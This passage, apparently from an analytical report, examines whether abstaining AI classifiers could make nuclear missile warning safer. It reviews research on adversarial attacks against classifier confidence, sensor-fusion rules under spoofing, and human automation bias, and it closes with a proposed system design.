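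Distance worked better for SCOPE than for Gogulapati. In SCOPE, distance had an AUROC of 0.884, against 0.819 for the best signal that used only the network's outputs. The tasks explain much of the difference, because Gogulapati tried to detect mistakes on familiar images and SCOPE tried to detect new kinds of accident. SCOPE's training had also taught the network to place similar accidents close together, which makes distance more meaningful. A warning classifier must handle both problems, so it may need top-class probability or an ensemble for ambiguous events and a separate distance test for new ones.

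SCOPE typically took about 290 seconds to abstain on the families it could catch. This was essentially the earliest it could abstain, since a window contains 30 readings taken ten seconds apart. In Blair's timeline, warning teams have to report their confidence four minutes after launch, before SCOPE would have completed one window. Faster sensors would allow shorter windows, but these might make slow changes even harder to see.

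### Limits for missile warning

None of these experiments used air-surveillance radar tracks or infrared signatures of missile launches. Little missile-warning data is public, and laboratories with access to classified records may know more than has been published.

Public radar data sets also have few classes. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses ten vehicle types from MSTAR, seven ship types from a satellite data set and seven aircraft classes from another, of which six are airliners and the seventh is "other". Unfamiliar inputs made by withholding one or two of these classes are much less varied than those a warning system receives, which have included the moon, sunlit clouds and decaying rocket bodies.

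MSTAR also contains only military vehicles, so confusing one type with another counts as an error even if a warning system would treat both as threats. The experiments do not measure how often a classifier would confidently label an unfamiliar but harmless object a threat, which is the error most likely to cause escalation.

The error rates are also far too high. In the earlier worked example, each sensor gave a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. Gogulapati's best classifiers mislabelled about 2% of the images they labelled, even with a guarantee and no unfamiliar inputs. The test sets were also too small to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. If a network labelled all 1,345 real images from similar angles correctly, we could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about one in 450.

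The number of needless abstentions is closer to what officers could manage. At the 1979 rate of display conferences, a classifier that needlessly abstained on 1% of these events would do so about 16 times a year, far less often than officers met about possible threats. The same 1% rate could produce far too many abstentions if the classifier judged every raw detection from the sensors, because most detections never reach a conference.

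## Experiments with spoofed inputs and conflicting sensors

An adversary can choose inputs specifically to cause errors, whereas the unfamiliar inputs in most of those experiments were not designed to do so. Spoofing experiments differ in what the attacker is trying to achieve.

| Attacker's aim | What the classifier does | Possible effect on a warning centre |
|---|---|---|
| Confident false label | Gives a wrong label with high confidence | An attack looks harmless, or a harmless event looks like an attack |
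| Distorted confidence | Gives the same label as before, with confidence that is too high or too low | Wrong labels pass the threshold and correct ones do not |
| Forced abstention | Abstains on an event it could have labelled | Officers have to check everything, or stop checking |

Nearly all of these experiments use photographs. The attacker changes the digital image slightly, often by no more than 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which people barely notice. This assumes that the attacker can edit what the sensor has recorded. Changing what a radar or an infrared satellite detects is usually harder, though an adversary who builds the object being detected doesn't need to keep the change small. The attacks' success rates are therefore useful as evidence of how classifiers fail, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone could fool a fielded sensor.

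### Confident false labels

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) took images of kinds that a classifier had never seen and altered them until it gave them a label the attacker chose. ODIN, a published method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, missed 97.4% of the altered images in one setting when its threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar images. The classifier was often more confident in these false labels than in its labels for familiar images, so raising the confidence threshold would have removed correct labels first. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) similarly found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reduced both its accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets.

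*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested detectors against an attacker who knows exactly how they work and alters each image to fool the classifier and the detector together. In each test, the researchers kept 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier and counted how many the detector accepted. They ran the tests on three sets of photographs, with each detector set to reject about 5% of unaltered images.

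| What the detector checks | Altered images it accepted |
|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 97–99.9% |
| Energy, a score calculated from all of the network's raw outputs | 97–99.9% |
| Distance from the training data | 97–100% |
| Activity inside the network | 98–100% |
| A second network trained against such attacks | 51–57% |
| The same second network, under a different type of attack | 38–96% |

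On one set of photographs, top-class probability had an AUROC of 0.027 for telling real inputs from false ones, meaning the attacker's false inputs usually received higher probabilities than real ones.

The distance check is a simplified version of a defence that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 to detect both deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs. Its failure here doesn't show that the full version would fail, but it fits a long pattern. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks designed for each of them. A test that uses only attacks designed to fool the classifier measures how a detector performs against attackers who don't try to evade it.

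The second network, the best detector in the table, owes most of its success to training against an informed attacker. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part of its training, the share of altered images it accepted rose from 54% to 99.8%. Even with that training, it accepted about 95% on two of the three sets of photographs when the attack limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel. These results are roughly what one would expect from Tramèr's proof that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

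### Distorted confidence

Abstention depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that slightly lowers the classifier's confidence in each correct label and raises it in each wrong one, stopping before any label changes. Because the error rate stays the same, monitoring it alone would not reveal the attack.

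In one test, a network labelled 77.7% of 50,000 photographs correctly. After changes to the photographs of at most half a percent of the brightness range, its accuracy was still 77.7%, but the 20% of labels with the highest confidence were almost all wrong.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, the network trained to abstain when unsure. One version labelled 78% of its test images, with a selective risk (the error rate on labelled images) of 0.67%. Under attack, with coverage held at 78%, the risk rose to 8.29%. The network would have been wrong on 6.46% of the images if it had labelled them all, and 6.46% divided by 0.778 is 8.3%, so practically every error was now among the images it labelled. Its error rate was therefore higher with abstention than without it.

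In another test, Galil and El-Yaniv used ten stand-in networks to design the changes and took only predicted labels from the network under attack. Average selective risk across all coverages rose from 7% to 46% for a single network and from 6% to 38% for an ensemble of five. Keeping a classifier secret would therefore give a military limited protection if an adversary could train something similar. The attacker must know the correct labels, but an adversary who launches the object knows what it is.

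More recent work has extended the attack to other kinds of data and models. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that label items in a network of connections, such as bank accounts linked by payments. They added or removed a few of the target's links. The label stayed the same in all 100 attempts, but confidence fell by 0.36 on average. Changing links at random also kept all 100 labels and lowered confidence by 0.24, so much of the drop did not depend on choosing the links carefully. The researchers point out that a fraud score that drops from 99% to 60% sends a case to manual review, which takes time and money. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports attacks on a network designed to express uncertainty about its own parameters. Even small changes made its uncertainty unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

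Defences that protect a classifier's label may do little to protect its confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a network trained on altered images was not significantly more robust to their attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that such a network performed poorly when the attack targeted its uncertainty. Mathematical certificates of robustness also focus almost exclusively on whether an attack can change the label, according to *CalCErt* (2026), which proposes limits on how much an attack can worsen calibration. Buyers of a "certified" classifier should ask whether the certificate covers the label or the confidence score.

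### Forced abstention

An attacker can make a classifier abstain by lowering its confidence far enough. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that small changes can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar and unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) measured both effects on a detector that used entropy. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 without an attack to 0.47 when the attacker altered only the familiar images. With an AUROC of 0.47, a classifier relying on this detector would abstain on familiar events about as readily as on unfamiliar ones.

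Some systems also choose who takes over when the classifier doesn't decide, and an attacker can influence that choice too. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues simulated a system that sent each photograph either to a classifier or to one of three experts. The attacker knew that one expert was competent in only a few categories.

| | Accuracy of a standard system | Accuracy after training against attacks |
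|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that disrupts the choice of expert | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends images to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

These are accuracy figures, and Montreuil and colleagues do not report how often the attacker caused the intended handover. A warning centre would need to know that rate at its own threshold, because the rate determines how many events reach the officers. The rate also matters for escalation, because an adversary could force abstentions to hide an attack or to make one seem likely.

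*Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a model's owner can make it report low confidence on chosen inputs while its labels stay correct. An insider could use this method to make a threat classifier abstain on those inputs, and an audit of accuracy would not reveal the change.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) shows that, in a simple model with one measurement, a decision-maker who sets the abstention rule optimally is never worse off than one who cannot abstain, even if people manipulate their inputs. This must hold because the optimal rule could be never to abstain. The result does not cover a designer who sets the wrong threshold.

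### What training with a reject option gains and loses

Adversarial training teaches a network to label altered examples correctly. Adding a reject option lets the network also abstain on them. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that most such methods do not penalize abstaining on an altered input. The network can then learn to reject slightly altered inputs that it could have labelled correctly, so an attacker could easily make it abstain. Their method penalizes rejection more heavily when the input has barely changed. On one standard set of photographs, it reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3%, including under attacks not used in training.

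In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) examined whether ordinary adversarial training makes a network better at abstaining. They attacked several networks trained this way and found the highest coverage at which selective risk stayed at 5%. The table compares that coverage with an ideal abstainer's.

| Training method | Correct labels under attack | Ideal coverage at 5% risk | Actual coverage at 5% risk |
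|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 52% | 55% | 26% |
| IKL-AT | 55% | 58% | 23% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50% | 53% | 18% |

IKL-AT gave more correct labels under attack than TRADES-AWP but could safely keep fewer of them. All three networks would have had to abstain on at least about three-quarters of the attacked images, and poor ranking would have caused roughly half of those abstentions. A buyer who compared only accuracy under attack would have chosen the wrong network for a system that abstains.

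Sournac and colleagues propose a method that trains the network to keep both its label and its confidence stable. It improved modestly on TRADES-AWP, raising average accuracy on unaltered and attacked images from 70.3% to 71.8% and reducing their measure of accepted errors by about 15%.

Defenses against spoofed inputs usually lower accuracy when nobody is attacking, as in the fall from 72.8% to 67.0% for Montreuil and colleagues. Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoided this loss by leaving the original classifier unchanged and using a second network only to decide when to abstain. That network was 86% accurate on unaltered images, against 93% for the classifier on the same set. However, the system abstained needlessly on about 5% of unaltered images. At the 1979 rate of display conferences, 5% would be about 80 needless abstentions a year, close to the number of possible threats that officers already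 met to discuss.

### When one source lies

A second sensor can protect against spoofing by forcing the attacker to fool both, but how much it helps depends on the rule that combines their readings.

One widely used rule comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a source divide its belief among single answers and groups of answers, including "could be anything". Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources for every pair of answers. It discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If K is the total for the contradictory pairs, the combined belief in answer A is

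m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs B, C whose overlap is A) / (1 − K)

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One source assigns a belief of 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B, while the other assigns 0.99 to C and 0.01 to B.

| | Second source: C (0.99) | Second source: B (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First source: A (0.99) | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
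| First source: B (0.01) | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001, both say B |

K is 0.9999, so the rule discards all but 0.0001 of the total and divides that remainder by 0.0001, which makes B certain. If A were a missile, B a meteor and C an aircraft, the system would report a meteor with certainty, although both sensors had rated a meteor very unlikely.

The problem arises because each source gives zero weight to the other's top answer, and multiplying by zero eliminates that answer permanently. A single spoofed source can therefore rule out the correct answer. Suppose two honest sensors each give "missile" 0.9 and "aircraft" 0.1, and a spoofed third sensor gives "aircraft" 1. Dempster's rule returns "aircraft" with certainty, and would do so even with twenty honest sensors. Bayes' theorem has the same weakness if the software treats a spoofed reading as impossible.

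Reserving a little belief for the possibility that a source is worthless fixes most of this problem. In Zadeh's example, moving 1% of each source's belief to "could be anything" gives A and C about 49% each and B about 1.5%. In the second example, reserving 10% for each of the three sensors gives about 69% for "missile" and 30% for "aircraft". Neither result is a sound basis for a label, so a classifier would abstain, which seems right when one sensor flatly contradicts two others.

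Yager's rule goes further and moves all of the contradictory belief to "could be anything". In Zadeh's example, that answer would get 0.9999 and B only 0.0001, which is effectively an abstention.

### Conflicting evidence about aircraft

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tested these rules on simulated flights of eight types of target, from airliners to air-to-air missiles. They divided each 20-second track into one-second pieces. Three classifiers labelled each piece, and the system combined their answers with each other and with those from earlier pieces.

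Bhutia and colleagues wanted to avoid the false certainty of Dempster's rule, but Yager's rule gives a pilot too little information. Their new rule therefore moves some of the conflict to pairs of target types that are hard to tell apart, so the system can answer "bomber or airliner". It was correct on 88% of pieces, against 85% for Dempster's rule, and errors on bombers fell from 475 pieces to 251. However, they count "bomber or airliner" as correct if the target is either one, so some of the gain comes from a kind of partial abstention. Such an answer may be useful to a pilot, but a commander deciding whether to shoot would still not know which one the target was.

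Conflicting sensor readings reduced performance more when the system estimated whether a target was hostile, because a target can turn towards or away from the aircraft while being tracked.

| Method | Accuracy on intent |
|---|---|
| Each second judged alone | 93% |
| Dempster's rule over time | 85% |
| Dempster's rule, with a restart when new evidence conflicts strongly with old | 93% |

Combining evidence over time made the system less accurate, because belief formed in the early seconds outweighed the target's current behavior. In one track, the errors began at the fifth piece. Restarting the combination returned accuracy to what it was without combining evidence, and the system was more confident in its correct answers.

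Restarting is sensible if the target has changed course, but a spoofed reading that strongly contradicted all earlier ones would cause the system to discard its genuine evidence and start again from the false reading. Bhutia and colleagues say that their method does not model deception. They did add random noise to the measurements, and at the highest noise level, accuracy on target type fell from 87% to 73%. But the noise affected every measurement at once, so the test does not show what happens when only one sensor is wrong.

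### One corrupted sensor, in the laboratory and in the field

Research on self-driving cars comes closer to that question. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) showed that combining sources does not guarantee robustness to noise in one of them, even in a simple linear model. Training a detector with noise in one source at a time made it more robust without harming its performance on clean data.

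Deliberate attacks are harder to train for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, attacked systems that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The combined systems usually withstood an attack on one sensor better than single-sensor systems. But training against attacks on one sensor could make the system more vulnerable to attacks on the other. A warning system trained only against spoofed radar might therefore handle spoofed infrared data worse than it did before that training.

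The closest field evidence comes from false satellite-navigation signals. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, reported in September 2024 that GPS spoofing was affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 in January. Some crews received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground, because the warning system was comparing a false position with its map. OPSGROUP was concerned that pilots were learning to ignore a warning that saves lives. The maritime data company Windward reported in June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, that interference was disrupting position data for nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf.

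These figures count affected aircraft and ships, not classifier errors, but they show that interference with one data source can be routine, last for months and affect people who are not its target. Aircraft and ships broadcast their GPS positions, so a classifier that relied on those broadcasts would receive the error too. Radar measures position without GPS, so a large gap between the radar and broadcast positions is a good reason to distrust the broadcast.

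### When conflict should trigger abstention

Chow's rule can determine whether to abstain when sensors conflict if the designer includes the chance of spoofing. Suppose two sensors each miss one attack in 100 and give a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000, and their errors are independent except for those caused by spoofing. One reports an attack and the other, which should be able to detect it, reports nothing. As before, the classifier abstains if the probability of attack is between 0.001 and 0.999.

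| Base rate | Could the attacker silence the second sensor? | Probability of attack | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | No | 0.00099 | "No threat", barely |
| 1 in 100,000 | Yes, in half of attacks | 0.05 | Abstain |
| 1 in 100 | No | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 1 in 100 | Yes, in half of attacks | 0.98 | Abstain |

In calm times, if neither sensor has been tampered with, one sensor's silence is just enough to dismiss an alarm from the other. It is no longer enough if an attacker might have caused the silence. The classifier should abstain even if the attacker could silence the sensor in only one attack in 100, which would make the probability of an attack about 0.002. An adversary might also fake the alarm when there is no attack. If that made false alarms ten times as common, the probability in the second row would fall to about 0.005, and the classifier should still abstain.

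The classifier should abstain when two sensors disagree if both could have detected the object, ordinary errors are too rare to be a likely explanation, and someone could plausibly have interfered with one of the sensors. The first condition excludes cases like Petrov's, in which the radars could not yet have detected anything. The software must also keep each sensor's report separate, because combining them can hide a disagreement.

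If a classifier abstains whenever its sensors disagree, anyone who can disturb one sensor can force an abstention, which is much easier than fooling two sensors into agreeing on a false label. The rule also does not help when a common-cause failure makes every source agree, as in the NORAD false alarm of November 1979.

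## Experiments on how people respond to uncertain warnings

If a classifier abstains because two sensors give conflicting readings, a person still has to decide what is happening. Experiments suggest that an officer who reads "cannot tell" behaves differently from one who never had a classifier. Designers often estimate how well the officer will do from records of people working without a machine, so their estimates may be unreliable.

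### When people follow a machine's label

How officers respond to an abstention probably depends partly on how much they trust the classifier's labels. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this kind of trust in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

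Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were obscured. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They could keep their first answer or switch.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It rose from about 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little are overconfident. If so, a short course on AI could make officers more likely to follow a wrong label.

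The curve is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. AI background and the other traits in the model explained very little of the variation in who switched, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly. The advice was right or wrong at random, so some switches corrected mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help.

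In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias, or over-reliance on automation, in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds about 8% of the time, and the comparison group about 18%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them.

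This is encouraging, but cadets are not serving officers. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did and before AI chatbots were common. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion. The analysis covers 516 rounds, and the cadets had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total.

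### What people do when the machine abstains

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested abstentions directly in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people to judge whether an animal was present in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on every photograph, meaning that it abstained and passed the photograph to a person. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions. The table gives the share of correct answers.

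| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that the AI deferred | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but could not see its guess. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but did not measure how long people spent on each photograph.

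Seeing the AI's guess did harm because people and the AI struggled with the same photographs. When the AI was right, people were often right already, so seeing its guess without the deferral message raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points. When the AI was wrong, seeing its guess lowered their accuracy by nearly nine points. People were also more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure.

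Hiding the AI's guess might help less in practice than in the experiment. The researchers chose photographs so that the guess was right exactly half of the time, but it was right for 58% of all the photographs the AI deferred. They also doubt that the result would hold for other data or uses. Even with the best message, people were right only 62% of the time on a task where random guessing gives 50%.

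In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's abstention can also change which errors people make. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The AI scored each cause separately, so it could abstain on one while making predictions about the others.

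Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's scores. For the other group, the researchers withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was or would have been withheld.

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
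| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, among conditions the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted, among conditions the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians gave no more unneeded treatments than they did without it, but they left about as many conditions untreated as when the AI misled them. Before starting, they had to confirm that an abstaining AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took an abstention to mean the condition was absent, or that the causes the AI did score came to mind more easily.

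The share of omitted treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only two points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so the result does not establish that experience solves the problem. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison.

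A threat classifier could create the same situation by labelling four tracks and abstaining on a fifth. If officers reacted as the clinicians did, they would partly treat "cannot tell" as "no threat" and miss more attacks. But officers trained under NORAD's reported Cold War rule, which counted an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, might treat it as a threat and raise more false alarms. Designers therefore need to measure misses and false alarms separately. Bondi and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, which could hide a shift from one to the other.

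Another option is to ask for the person's judgement before deciding whether to show the machine's. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people assessed defendants' risk before trial. The software showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score. With a threat classifier, an officer would have to form an opinion before seeing any label, which might be practical for a slow track but not for a missile three minutes away.

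### Graded alarms and repeated false alarms

An alarm can also report how likely a threat is instead of giving a yes/no label. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested alarms that indicated likelihood through colours or speech, on people who were also doing a tracking task. These graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. A classifier that used them would still need to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

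Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish compliance (how people respond when an alarm sounds) from reliance (how much they trust the absence of an alarm). Abstentions could plausibly change both. Officers may stop checking the cases where the classifier abstains if those cases never turn out to be real threats. If they know that the classifier abstains when unsure, they may also pay less attention when it reports nothing.

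Frequent false alarms can sharply reduce compliance. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In the earlier worked example, an alarm from a single sensor in calm times had a 9% chance of being real. Officers who therefore responded to only 9% of these alarms would ignore 91% of the real ones.

Abstentions would coincide with real attacks even less often. If one event in 100,000 were an attack, and the classifier were ten times as likely to abstain on an attack as on any other event, about one abstention in 10,000 would involve an attack, so an officer could check abstentions for a whole career without finding an attack.

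False alarms do not always cause this kind of alarm fatigue. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined US air-traffic control in 2009 and found that nearly half of the collision alerts were false, but saw no sign that this made controllers ignore true ones. Controllers could see the traffic for themselves and often acted before the alert. A warning officer with direct access to sensor data might stay attentive for the same reason.

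Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Abstaining is supposed to make the remaining labels more accurate, so officers may check those labels less and become less likely to catch a confident false label on a spoofed input.

### How much an operator adds beyond the machine

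A person can have the final say and still contribute almost nothing to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that contribution. If Y is the machine's label and X is the operator's decision, the operator's share is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the operator's decision, which measures how uncertain the decision is before anyone sees the label. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The share that remains, H(X|Y)/H(X), is 0 for an operator who always follows the label and 1 for an operator who ignores it.

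If a machine labels half of all events "threat" and the operator follows each label 90% of the time, H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator overrode about one label in 60, the share would be 12%.

An operator can have a high share without helping. Someone who overrode one label in ten at random would also have a share of 47%, but would make a good machine's labels less accurate.

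Douer and Meyer tested the model in 2019 with 60 students, who sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items by their length. The students and the machine differed in sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between the two classes' averages, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the classes are easier to tell apart.

| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Best share | Actual share | Best combined d′ | Actual combined d′ |
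|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In the second row, students with poor information should nearly always have followed the machine, but they overrode it far too often. Student and machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, which corresponds to about 84% correct answers, compared with 87% for the machine alone. The combination beat both the student and the machine only when the two were equally sensitive.

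A classifier gives the same output for every event on which it abstains, so by this formula the operator's share of those decisions is 100%, but that does not make the operator any better at them. In Bondi and colleagues' best condition, accuracy was 62%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, the lowest value that Douer and Meyer considered. Douer and Meyer's model suggests that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks, such as a launch notice or a call to the radar site.

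The model is a limited guide to warning centres because it leaves out time pressure and assumes that operators know how good the machine is. It predicts that operators will rely less on a machine whose designers weighed errors differently than they do. In one example, the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, but a large difference in how the operator and the designers weighed errors raised the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who thinks a false alarm is much worse than the designers did may therefore have good reason to override an accurate classifier.

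### Accurate information and poor judgement

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI could contribute to a nuclear war even with people in charge, by worsening known weaknesses in human judgement. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of deaths. Another is limited attention, which can lead people to focus on an immediate goal, such as stopping an attack, and overlook remote consequences, such as famine. AI adds pressure because warnings, images and reports can arrive faster than people can absorb them.

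Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more deaths among US troops. A strike that would kill 100,000 civilians had 31.6% support, and one that would kill 2 million had 27.6%. When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Slovic and Lin point out that everyone had explicit casualty estimates, so more accurate information from an AI would not have prevented the numbing.

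The survey is good evidence that the available options affect what people will support, but weaker evidence about AI in a crisis, because it involved no AI, no warning of an attack and no deadline. The misidentified Chinese cargo of 2026 is closer to what Slovic and Lin fear. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision, but people also caught it.

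Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Slovic and Lin. The West Point results are partly evidence against their view, because they suggest that training can make people less likely to follow a machine when it is wrong. However, the cadets were identifying aircraft, not making decisions that could kill millions of people.

Abstaining reduces the number of false labels, but somebody has to read every abstention. If Slovic and Lin are right about overload, a classifier that abstained hundreds of times in a crisis would make it worse. Adding a third output could also change how officers see the other two. They might find a "threat" label more convincing because the classifier could have abstained and didn't.

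### From laboratory tasks to a duty officer

Laboratory tasks are good for showing that a message changes behaviour, because researchers can compare responses to different messages about the same kind of event. They are much less useful for predicting how often a duty officer would make a particular error. Half of Bondi and colleagues' photographs contained an animal and 40% of Douer and Meyer's items were defective, whereas a missile-warning officer may never see an attack. The rewards were also small, with cadets earning 0.1% of their course points and clinicians a $50 gift card.

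The participants mostly worked alone and could not seek more information. A duty officer can call the sensor site, as officers did in 1980, so the experiments may underestimate the value of abstaining when there is time for a call. The experiments are closer to the situation of a Patriot crew, or of officers watching a submarine-launched missile, who have little time to check.

Petrov's judgement in 1983 relied partly on beliefs about US strategy, which participants could not have used in any of these tasks. Organisations also limit what individual judgement can achieve. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can cause errors by requiring even unbiased operators to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An experiment on the individual officers on duty in June 1980 would have found good judgement but missed the bomber alert that the rules required. Testing for such errors would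 require a whole command post working under its real procedures.

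## How an abstaining warning classifier could be built

Since 1980, NORAD has used several of the checks that an abstaining classifier needs. Researchers have tried others on photographs, radar images and simulated accidents. The rules for what people should do after the classifier abstains are mostly proposals, because nobody seems to have published a test of them in a command post.

| Step | What the system does | What supports it |
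|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data | Confirms that each message is live, intact and consistent with what the sensors sent | NORAD's repairs after its false alarms |
| 2. Score each sensor | Calculates how strongly each sensor's data favour an attack | Decision theory, and the use officers made of direct sensor data in 1980 |
| 3. Test for unfamiliarity | Measures how far each input lies from the training data | Experiments with mixed results, none on missile warning |
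| 4. Compare the sensors | Measures conflict before combining any scores | Experiments on public data |
| 5. Apply the thresholds | Chooses a label or abstains | Proofs that hold if the probabilities and costs are right |
| 6. Report | Sends the label, or an abstention with its reason | Mostly a proposal |

### Checking the data and scoring each sensor

Step 1 deals with faults in the messages. Each message needs a time and a serial number so that software can detect gaps and stale data. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses describes a processor that does part of this job by tracking the age of messages and deleting duplicates. Duplicates occur because the system sends each detection over both a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a classifier that received both copies could count one detection as two.

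The most useful consistency rule is probably that every missile in an outgoing warning must match a detection by a named sensor. After June 1980, NORAD added a similar check that compared outgoing messages with incoming data. The check should run on separate equipment, because a fault that corrupts a message could also disable a check on the same computer. NORAD set a precedent for this when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to the Department of Defense memo of June 1980.

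Test data need a marker that makes the live system reject them. Regional crews already begin voice reports of simulated launches by saying "exercise" three times. But people can set a marker wrongly. An operator's error once caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send test data as real data. A separate test centre is better protection. NORAD built one for $16 million, according to GAO.

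Step 2 keeps each sensor's evidence separate. In 1980 the warning satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watch for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four main command posts. Hart and Goldwater explain that duty officers could therefore compare the calculation from the sensors with a separate one from NORAD. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD. An abstaining design would give every command post a separate likelihood ratio for each sensor and leave the political context for step 5.

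Each score also needs a note of whether the sensor could have detected the object yet, because its silence means nothing until then.

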